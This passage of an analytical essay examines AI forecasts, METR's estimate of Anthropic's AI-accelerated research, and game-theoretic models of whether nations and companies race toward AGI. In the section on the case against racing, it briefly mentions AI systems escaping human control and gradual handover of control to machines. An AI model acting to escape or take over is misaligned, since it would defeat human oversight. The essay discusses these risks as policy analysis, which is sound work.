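METR's estimate may also be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and evidence that the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects. It had also expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely, so the estimate does not simply confirm what its researchers already believed. Most of them, but not all, agreed with the twofold estimate.

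Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

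METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so readers can't judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

Some critics also question METR's independence, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation to do this work. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Under METR's updated policy, a researcher who receives such an offer must withdraw from the project.

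On balance, the report is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence that it has doubled its pace. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration rests on a judgement that outsiders cannot test, though METR's access makes that judgement more credible than most outside guesses. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

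### One forecaster's revisions

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved later and then earlier since he and his colleagues published AI 2027. By the time it came out in April 2025, new modelling and evidence had already pushed his median forecast to 2028. The team considered setting the story a year later but decided that the extra work would not change its implications.

The group released a new model at the end of 2025, when Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. The model gave later dates largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Newspapers reported the change as a delay to the predicted catastrophe. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median. Some had also mistaken Lifland's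 settings, the default on the model's website, for Kokotajlo's view.

The later revisions all brought the date forward. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median had moved to mid-2028. Their reasons included the strong performance of Opus 4.6, a faster trend, and METR's updated set of time-horizon tasks. By August his median was November 2027, after the group had added forecasts based on coding speed-ups and company revenue. Lifland and Halstead kept medians more than a year later than his, although they helped build the same model.

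After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was now making progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group had lengthened its timelines at the end of 2025 partly because it expected less help from AI at this stage, and METR's estimate, if correct, weakens that reason.

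For the new forecast, the group tried several methods:

- Extrapolating AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, put a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027.
- Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic had automated gave late 2027.
- Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the existing model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

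The February 2027 date deserves the least trust, because it comes from a part of the model that its makers had considered very unlikely, and they haven't yet worked out why the model was wrong. Most of the other dates depend on figures from inside Anthropic, so an error in those figures could shift several dates together. The group also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

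Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described faster progress. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5. Kokotajlo's three revisions in 2026 all went in the same direction, which could mean he was reacting too slowly. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the pattern isn't strong evidence of this.

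### Who has been right so far?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

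Todd included his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most people's and still often too low.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
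| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error may have been in mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take several years, but AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

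The Forecasting Research Institute similarly concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to doubt the panel's date of 2050, though it doesn't show how much earlier the date should be.

AI 2027 was comparatively accurate. Its authors estimate that events have moved somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, but the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

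These results are less decisive than the number of misses suggests, because many of the forecasts failed for the same reason. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a forecaster who sees a score double from 2% to 4% should expect it to later rise from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%.

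Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. A forecaster could therefore have been right to expect both rapid progress on benchmarks and little change outside the AI industry. Neither result shows when AI will be able to replace a company's researchers, and nobody can score forecasts of that until it happens or the predicted dates pass.

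## Does believing that AGI is near make rivals race?

Forecasts of AGI in late 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. A government that believes the early dates might race, because it would have no time to catch up with a rival that reached AGI first. It might also hold back, because the danger would be near too. Lawfare warns that leaders who think the contest will be over in a few years could rationalise almost anything to win it. The formal models allow either reaction, depending on how the danger compares with the prize and on the benefits racing brings before AGI arrives.

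### The prize and the danger

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of a shared catastrophe.

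A country that races alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so before counting the danger, racing alone gains it

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Abraham and colleagues use only symbols, so the numbers in the examples below are invented. In them, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Racing alone then raises a country's chance of a prize worth 80 from 50% to 70%, and G is 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a smaller danger and a larger one.

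| | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| This country races alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both race | 50 | 40 |
| Its rival races alone | 34 | 24 |

The smaller danger produces a prisoner's dilemma and the larger one a coordination game. The switch comes where c equals G.

In the coordination game, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above G/c. This threshold is 80% when c is 20 and 40% when c is 40. Restraint is therefore possible but fragile when the danger is only slightly larger than the prize.

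### What happens during the wait

The discussion so far has left out when AGI will arrive. Abraham and colleagues include this by dividing time into rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, so a lower p means a shorter timeline. If a round is a year and p is 0.9, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and an average of nine years pass before the year it arrives.

In every round without AGI, the countries earn interim returns from the AI they already have. Each earns C if both hold back, and a country that races alone earns F. In the simpler version of the model, each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then stable, meaning that neither country gains by racing alone, when

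((1 − p)/p)(G − c) < C − F

Multiplying both sides by p/(1 − p), the average number of rounds spent waiting, makes the condition easier to read. The left side becomes G − c, the racer's net gain when AGI arrives, and the right side becomes the income the racer gives up over the whole wait.

With the smaller danger (c = 10), racing alone gains a country 6 when AGI arrives. Suppose racing also costs it 1 per round, perhaps because haste is expensive or causes accidents that scare off customers. If the average wait is longer than six rounds, the lost income outweighs the gain. Restraint is therefore stable only if p is above 6/7, meaning AGI has less than about a 14% chance of arriving in each round, so in this case believing that AGI is near favours racing.

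With the larger danger, where c is 20, a country that races alone loses 4 when AGI arrives. If it also earns an extra 1 per round because faster development gives it better products to sell, racing is worthwhile when the average wait is longer than four rounds. Restraint is therefore stable only if p is below 0.8, meaning that AGI has more than a 20% chance of arriving in each round. In this case, believing that AGI is near favours restraint.

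The date matters only when the final payoff and the interim income pull in opposite directions, as they do in both examples.

| | Holding back earns more during the wait (C > F) | Racing earns more during the wait (F > C) |
|---|---|---|
| Prize outweighs danger (G > c) | Restraint is stable only if AGI is far off | Restraint is never stable |
| Danger outweighs prize (c > G) | Restraint is always stable | Restraint is stable only if AGI is near |

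Abraham and colleagues list a high p, or a distant AGI, among the conditions that make cooperation easier. That is true in the top left of the table, but in the bottom right a high p makes cooperation harder.

For companies, the right-hand column is probably more realistic, because a developer that moves faster usually has more to sell. If so, expecting AGI sooner never turns stable restraint into a race in this version of the model. Companies will race regardless of the date if they think the prize outweighs the danger, while those that think the danger is greater will find restraint easier as AGI approaches. A government that funds a crash programme might be in the left-hand column, since it pays for the work and may receive little of the revenue.

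Even when restraint is stable, each country still has to be confident that its rival will hold back too. The next table adds the assumption that racing changes a country's interim income by the same amount whatever its rival does.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | c = 10, racing costs 1 per round | c = 20, racing earns 1 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Race | Hold back if over 85% confident in the rival |
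| 25% | Race | Hold back if over 95% confident |
| 10% | Hold back if over 70% confident | Race |
| 5% | Hold back whatever the rival does | Race |

In the right-hand column, a nearer date lowers the confidence a country needs in its rival, but never below 80%. Two governments that both fear AGI and expect it soon could still race if neither had that much confidence in the other.

### When rivals can retaliate

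Real countries don't choose a pace once and keep it for ever. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version in which both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race permanently. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If D is what each country earns per round when both race, their condition for stable restraint simplifies to

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)G + p(F − D)

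A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start, but this helps only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, which has probability 1 − p. Once the rival reacts, the two race on equal terms, and the country that broke the agreement has exposed both to the shared danger. It also receives a payoff of D instead of C in every later round.

The threat of retaliation makes restraint much easier to sustain. In the example with c at 10, if C is 5, F is 4 and D is 3, restraint was stable only with p above 6/7 when pace was fixed. Now p only has to be above 1/3, so the chance of AGI arriving in a round can be as high as two-thirds. In the example with c at 20, if C is 4, F is 5 and D is 3, restraint is stable at any date. But if both countries earned more by racing than by holding back (D larger than C), a long enough wait would undermine restraint.

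Abraham and colleagues point out that retaliation works only if a country can detect that its rival is racing. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice and respond, so faster detection can make up for a shorter timeline. In the example with c at 10, suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within a year. If detection takes a year, p is 0.2 and restraint fails. If detection takes three months, p is about 0.67 per round and restraint holds, even with the interim returns cut to a quarter to match the shorter rounds.

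Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive also helps rivals cooperate. If both sides know that a prisoner's dilemma will end after a fixed number of rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one, because there are no later rounds to affect. Knowing that, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Rivals would face this problem if they agreed on the exact date of AGI, but they have a reason to keep cooperating if they can't tell which round is the last.

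### What the model leaves out

In Abraham and colleagues' model, racing affects who builds AGI first and how dangerously, but not when. Real racers hope to bring the date forward, and p should fall if they succeed. The model also keeps p the same in every round, so the expected wait for AGI never gets shorter. It can compare rivals who expect a short wait with rivals who expect a long one, but it can't represent rivals whose forecast moves from 2030 to 2027. Rivals who could see that p would soon fall below the level at which restraint is stable would have less reason to start holding back.

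The danger in the model also doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, though it probably should, because researchers will have done less safety work if AGI arrives sooner. In the example with c at 10, early arrival might raise c above 16, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A short timeline would then favour restraint.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two reckless projects might be more dangerous than one, but their model assigns the same loss, c, to both situations. Without interim returns, this simplification is why a country always does better by joining a race that its rival has started. Suppose instead that one racer reduces everyone's payoff by 20 and two racers reduce it by 40. If its rival races, a country then gets 24 by holding back and 20 by joining in, so it does better to hold back whatever the rival does.

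The model also gives both countries the same beliefs about the prize, the danger and the date, although Washington and Beijing almost certainly differ on these.

### Near and distant finish lines

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares short and long races more directly. In its model, teams must complete a number of development steps to reach AI supremacy in some field. Each step brings in some income, and the first team to finish wins a much larger prize. Careful teams pay for safety at every step. Reckless teams skip this expense and work s times as fast, but they risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, as in models of evolution, rather than calculate the best one.

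Han and colleagues call a race "early" if the prize, divided by the number of steps, is much larger than the income from one step, and "late" if it is much smaller. In an early race almost nothing matters except the prize. Two careful teams share it. Two reckless teams also share it and finish s times as fast, but each keeps its share only if it avoids disaster. Everyone is therefore better off being careful when the risk of disaster is above

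1 − 1/s

Careful behaviour doesn't necessarily spread at that level of risk, because a reckless team facing a careful one takes the whole prize. Caution spreads only when the risk is above

1 − 1/(3s)

If recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, recklessness spreads and is better for the group. Above 78%, teams become careful without regulation. Between the two, every team would be better off if all were careful, but competition makes them reckless.

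A 60% risk of disaster falls in that middle range. In simulations with this risk, recklessness dominated when the end of the race was near, and careful strategies took over when it was far away. In one simulation, each step brings in 4 for the teams to share, safety costs a team 1, and a reckless team has a 10% chance per step of getting caught and losing that step's income. Against a careful rival, a reckless team averages 2.16 per step, or 0.86 after allowing for the 60% risk, while two careful teams earn 1 each. Recklessness is therefore worthwhile only when a large prize is close.

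In long races, by contrast, teams may be more careful than is good for their own earnings if disaster is unlikely but regulators often catch reckless teams. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in such cases. This advice doesn't transfer well to AGI, because their measure of social welfare is the average payoff of the teams in the race, which leaves out any bystanders killed in a catastrophe. Even when they let a disaster spread, it spreads only to other teams.

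Adding teams to an early race widens the range of conditions in which competition produces harmful recklessness and eliminates the range in which teams become careful on their own, because a single reckless team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know only whether a race will end early or late, not exactly when. That should be encouraging because forecasts change often, but "early" in their sense depends on how the prize per step compares with what each step earns, not on the calendar date. A race with 100 steps and a prize of 10,000 is early if each step earns 4, because the prize is worth 100 per step. If each step earned 1,000, a race of the same length would be late. AI companies' revenue has grown quickly, so current income may restrain them more than it did a few years ago, provided that unsafe behaviour puts that income at risk.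 Current income wouldn't restrain a company that expected AGI to be worth vastly more than anything it sells today.

### Altman's case for arriving early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in February 2023 that a short timeline could make cooperation easier. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects might at some point have to agree to limit how quickly they increased their computing power. His reasons for wanting AGI to come early, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, were that "shorter timelines seem more amenable to coordination" and would probably lead to a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

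A compute overhang is spare computing power that developers could use as soon as they found a better method. If everyone stopped work on AGI for ten years while chips kept improving, whoever built it afterward could scale it up very quickly. If developers already use most of the available chips, they have to wait for new ones before each further advance.

Altman's post didn't explain why coordination would be easier. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by two outsiders who were not fully convinced themselves, gives the reasons they thought most likely. Only a handful of companies were at the frontier at the time, all of them Western, and most took the dangers seriously, at least in public. Training a leading model also needed so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. Later there might be more companies, some of them Chinese,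 and some might need less conspicuous equipment.

This argument concerns features that Abraham and colleagues hold fixed, and it fits Han and colleagues' finding that an early race becomes more reckless with more teams. But a short timeline helps only by keeping the number of competitors low. Someone who forecasts in 2026 that AGI is two years away has to count the competitors that exist in 2026, rather than assume that the conditions of 2023 still apply.

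The essay also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then study the powerful systems themselves and governments can respond to something concrete. Whether this justifies going faster now depends on how many months are lost before takeoff for each month gained during it. One reader guessed that a pause would add six months now but remove three later, in which case going faster makes sense only if the later months are more than twice as valuable. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Neither figure is based on data. A third reader objected that companies can choose how fast they work, but can't choose a slow takeoff if the technology makes it fast.

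In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a fuller version of the case for speed and explains why he doubts it. If responsible developers have a two-year lead and use it to slow down now, safety researchers get two more years with weak systems. If they keep the lead until just before AGI, researchers can spend those two years on the systems that matter. Going faster might also bring a frightening accident years before AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the shock could persuade rival companies to agree on a truce.

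Alexander doubted that the lead would last that long. DeepMind thought it had a lead until OpenAI caught up, and competitors matched OpenAI's models within months. He argued that moving fast had advanced all the companies together and used up time that safety researchers needed. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left eight years to prepare instead of twenty, though he suspected they had overreacted. The plan also requires companies that race now to become cautious later, when they would have the most to lose by it.

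OpenAI's Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Under this clause, a short timeline is supposed to end the race. Alexander asks who would decide the odds, what would count as AGI, and which rivals would qualify. An industry-wide forecast can't settle these questions, because the clause concerns one project's chance of success.

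Readers on LessWrong questioned whether OpenAI's behaviour fitted Altman's argument. One agreed that short timelines might help coordination, but only if developers were trying to coordinate. This reader thought the release of ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, raises a similar problem with the argument about computing power. Altman later sought to increase the supply of AI chips, which, by his own reasoning in 2023, would make the arrival of AGI more dangerous.

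Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* supports only half of Altman's claim. In its scenario where AI research is not fully automated until around 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, which could make agreement harder than it would be among a few Western companies. But the paper forecasts a slower takeoff in that scenario than if AI research were automated soon, whereas Altman predicted a faster one.

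Altman's claim is plausible for a small group of companies that already want to cooperate. But he offered little reason to think that a short timeline would make companies want to cooperate.

### The case against racing even if AGI is close

People who want their country to race usually assume that AGI could come soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, initially grant both assumptions and still argue that racing is against a country's own interests.

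They start with a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They caution that only the order of these numbers matters. They first lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1, because they think advocates of racing underestimate the danger. AI systems might escape human control, but there are other possible catastrophes that alignment research wouldn't prevent. Someone could misuse an obedient AI to seize power, a country that feared losing could start a preventive war, or societies could gradually hand control to machines.

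Racing would also make alignment harder. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of models and use it in their own work before a more capable one arrives. Tests for dangerous abilities are much less useful if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Legislation and diplomacy are slow, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that better AI could speed them up enough to keep pace.

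Lowering the payoff from mutual racing doesn't change anyone's best choice, since 1 is still better than 0. The second revision lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because coming first might not bring dominance. To dominate, a country might need AI many steps ahead of its rival's. AI companies can't yet reliably stop a powerful state from stealing their models, and a state that feared permanent defeat could sabotage or bomb a data centre. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, the leader might pull far ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its AI.

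Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a country that races alone now does no better than one that holds back alongside its rival. But this only weakly supports restraint, because both choices have a payoff of 3 if the rival holds back, and racing is still better if the rival races. A country with even slight doubts that its rival will hold back should therefore race.

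For restraint to make sense, the payoffs would have to change further. If racing alone were worse than mutual restraint, the countries would be in a coordination game. If joining a race were worse than losing it, a country should hold back even if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that joining might be worse, because human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, but they don't include this in their numbers or take a position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

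They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. In 2025 they didn't think a real race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and anyone could download many advanced models.

They consider two ways to change the payoffs. One is deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage or attack any project that gets too close to superintelligence. They think this deserves most attention when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is imminent. But it could escalate to nuclear war, and it would probably work only temporarily, because as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to do without the huge data centres that make such projects easy to find and attack.

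Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer enforceable agreements, in which inspections detect cheating and penalties such as severe economic sanctions make it unprofitable. Racing is no safer if AGI is only a year away, but inspections may not be ready in time, which is the most serious problem a near date poses for their argument. Governments could start with measures that need less preparation, such as mandatory safety tests and monitoring for dangerous abilities, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also recommend. Those measures would reduce some of the danger but do little to reassure a government that feared its rival was about to win.

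## What happens when rivals expect different timelines?

Two governments that both want to hold back can still race because each is unsure what the other believes. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same beliefs in their model and leave this possibility to future work.

### How a suspicion starts a race

In the example where the danger c is 20 and racing alone gains a country 16 before counting the danger, a country should hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will too (16/20). Suppose Washington and Beijing both put the danger at 20, but each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other puts it at only 10. A government that sees a danger of 10 always races in this model, so neither side can be more than 75% confident that the other will hold back, which is below the 80% threshold.

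A country that is 75% confident its rival is cautious expects 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 24 = 51 from holding back and 0.75 × 56 + 0.25 × 40 = 52 from racing. Both therefore race and get 40 each instead of 60, even though each correctly thought the other was probably cautious. The same doubt would not make them race if both put the danger at 40, because they would then need only 40% confidence to hold back.

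Better intelligence doesn't necessarily prevent a race. Suppose each government secretly learns that the other also puts the danger at 20, but neither knows that the other has found out. Washington thinks Beijing still has its 25% suspicion of Washington and will race because of it, so Washington races too. Beijing reasons the same way. Each side knows that the other fears AGI, but they still race because this isn't common knowledge.

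Disagreement about when AGI will arrive can have the same effect, even if the two sides agree about everything else. In the earlier example, where the danger is 20 and racing earns an extra 1 per round, a country that gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving each round will hold back if it is over 95% confident that its rival will too. A country that puts the chance at 10% will race whatever its rival does. If Washington's estimate is 25% and Beijing's is 10%, and each knows the other's estimate, both will race. If both had put the chance at 25%, they could have held back.

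In the example where the danger is 10 and each round of racing lowers a country's payoff by 1, the country that expects AGI sooner always races, and its rival then races too. Here they could have held back if both had expected a long wait. In both examples, one country's forecast is enough to start a race, even though its rival's forecast would have allowed restraint.

### How small doubts spread

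Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that a much smaller suspicion can be enough. In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. A country that builds pays a cost that only its own leaders know. If it builds alone it also gains μ, and if it alone holds back it loses a larger amount, d. When a country thinks its rival will build with probability q, it builds if its own cost is below

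(1 − q)μ + qd

A leader whose cost is below μ builds whatever the rival does. Everyone else would rather that neither side built.

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 10, μ is 0.4, and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 5% of leaders would then build whatever they expected their rival to do. But a leader who sees a 5% chance that the rival will build will also build if their own cost is below 0.88, and 11% of leaders have costs that low. Once leaders expect 11% of their rivals to build, 18% want to build. The share then rises to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. These steps all take place in the leaders' reasoning, so no weapons need to appear first. An arms race is certain, even though there is a 90% chance that neither leader is among the 5% who would always build.

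The contagion requires leaders at every level of reluctance. If 5% of leaders were aggressive and all the others had costs above 4, the first step would reach nobody and the reasoning would stop there. A government therefore needs to know both that fanatics are rare on the other side and that few others there are almost as willing to race.

In a race to AGI, the hidden cost in Baliga and Sjöström's model would include how dangerous a leader thinks haste is, and perhaps how soon they expect the danger. The model fits imperfectly because it assumes that the two leaders' costs are unrelated, whereas American and Chinese officials can read the same forecasts and test results. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a shared influence wouldn't prevent the race as long as the leaders still differed enough.

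A more encouraging result is that no contagion can occur if one country's cost is common knowledge. In the numerical example, if everyone knew that Beijing's cost was above 0.88, Beijing could hold back despite the 5% chance that Washington was aggressive. Washington would know this and could hold back too, unless it really was aggressive. So one government might stop the spiral by making its fears so plain that nobody doubted them.

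### What talks can repair

Leaders struggle to make their fears plain by talking, because even a leader who plans to race wants the rival to hold back. A promise to be peaceful is therefore weak evidence on its own. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find that talk can work even when nobody can enforce a promise.

In this version, each leader sends a conciliatory or an aggressive message before deciding whether to build. The most reluctant leaders send the conciliatory message sincerely. The toughest leaders also send it, hoping to arm against a trusting rival. Leaders in between care most about matching the rival's choice, so they send the aggressive message because it lets them predict what the rival will do. If both leaders send the aggressive message, both hold back, because each can infer that the other is tough but not tough enough to build whatever the rival does. If the messages differ,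 both build.

After two conciliatory messages, each side knows that the other is not in the middle group. This breaks the chain of reasoning, which can spread only through that group. Suppose that in the example above only 1% of leaders would always build (μ is 0.08). Without talks, a race is still certain. With talks, Baliga and Sjöström's equations have a solution in which both sides hold back 65% of the time and both build 13% of the time. In the other 22%, one side builds while the other, having trusted it, holds back.

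That last outcome is a risk of talking. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the 1935 naval accord, which limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's. Hitler signed it without intending to respect it. They think both sides may have been sincere about the 1963 test ban treaty.

Talks help only if most leaders would prefer mutual restraint. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to race whatever the other does, so there is no misunderstanding to clear up. Meetings between the US and Chinese governments could accomplish a lot if both fear AGI and merely doubt each other, but little if either thinks the gains from winning outweigh the danger.

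### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much two states would have to fear superintelligence before a moratorium served their own interests. Each state either pauses or races, and the result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
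- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with a benefit of 1 from winning safely.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how loosely a lead in capability predicts who wins.

If both states pause, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing gives a state a fixed boost in speed but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Between equals (Δ = 0), a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if C is above

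(W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1

A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. The table shows both costs for equally capable states, using the three settings Roussel and colleagues chose for their charts.

| | Will pause if the rival pauses | Will pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
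| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to define four strategic worlds, including "Preemption", "Trust" and "Safe Harmony". In Preemption, C is so low that both states race. In Trust, C lies between the two thresholds, so each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. In Safe Harmony, C is high enough that both pause even without trust.

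The fourth world, "Subversion", requires one state to be well ahead. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both pause, with a winner's advantage of 1 and low uncertainty. If C is above about 1, the leader will pause whatever its rival does. The trailing state can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will race unless C is above about 3.7. If C is 2, then, the leader pauses and the trailing state races. Above 3.7 both pause, and trust is no longer an issue because the leader would have paused anyway.

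Uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier in this model because it makes racing less useful. When equally matched rivals face low uncertainty, one that races alone wins 82% of the time. If the uncertainty (σ) doubles, it wins only 68% of the time, though racing carries the same risk of catastrophe. Uncertainty about a rival's beliefs makes restraint harder, as Baliga and Sjöström's model shows. A pause would therefore have the best chance if rivals were unsure what it takes to build superintelligence but knew each other's fears.

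Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their equations, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. Two governments might have no idea when superintelligence would arrive but feel certain that whoever led in computing power would build it first. They would have a low σ and a strong reason to race. A wide spread of forecasts therefore doesn't by itself put rivals in the safer rows of the table.

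The model also assumes that both states have the same C. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work, but their formulas can be used to work through an example. Suppose the winner's advantage is 1, uncertainty is low, and Washington puts C at 3 while Beijing puts it at 1. Beijing races because its C is below 1.6. Washington would pause if Beijing did, but its C is below 8.9, so it races too. If Washington were unsure of Beijing's view, it would need to be about 48% confident that Beijing would pause before pausing itself. The earlier example required 80%, so neither percentage is a guide to how much trust real governments need.

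Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. These include open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed that year. Most of this evidence is Western and from 2023 and 2024, so it gives little indication of whether Beijing's fears are rising too. That matters because one unworried state is enough to start a race in their model. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

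*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that racing is the only rational strategy even if it endangers everyone. It argues that a state that deploys AGI quickly has at least some chance of controlling it, while the state that comes second has none. This is a good reason to race against a rival that will deploy AGI anyway, but a much weaker one if the rival would stop too, because then neither state would come second.

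### Acting before a rival gains power

Instead of racing, a state that expects its rival to reach AGI first could attack or sabotage the rival while it still can. Because war is costly, two states should in principle always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states may fail to do so. They have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a settlement.

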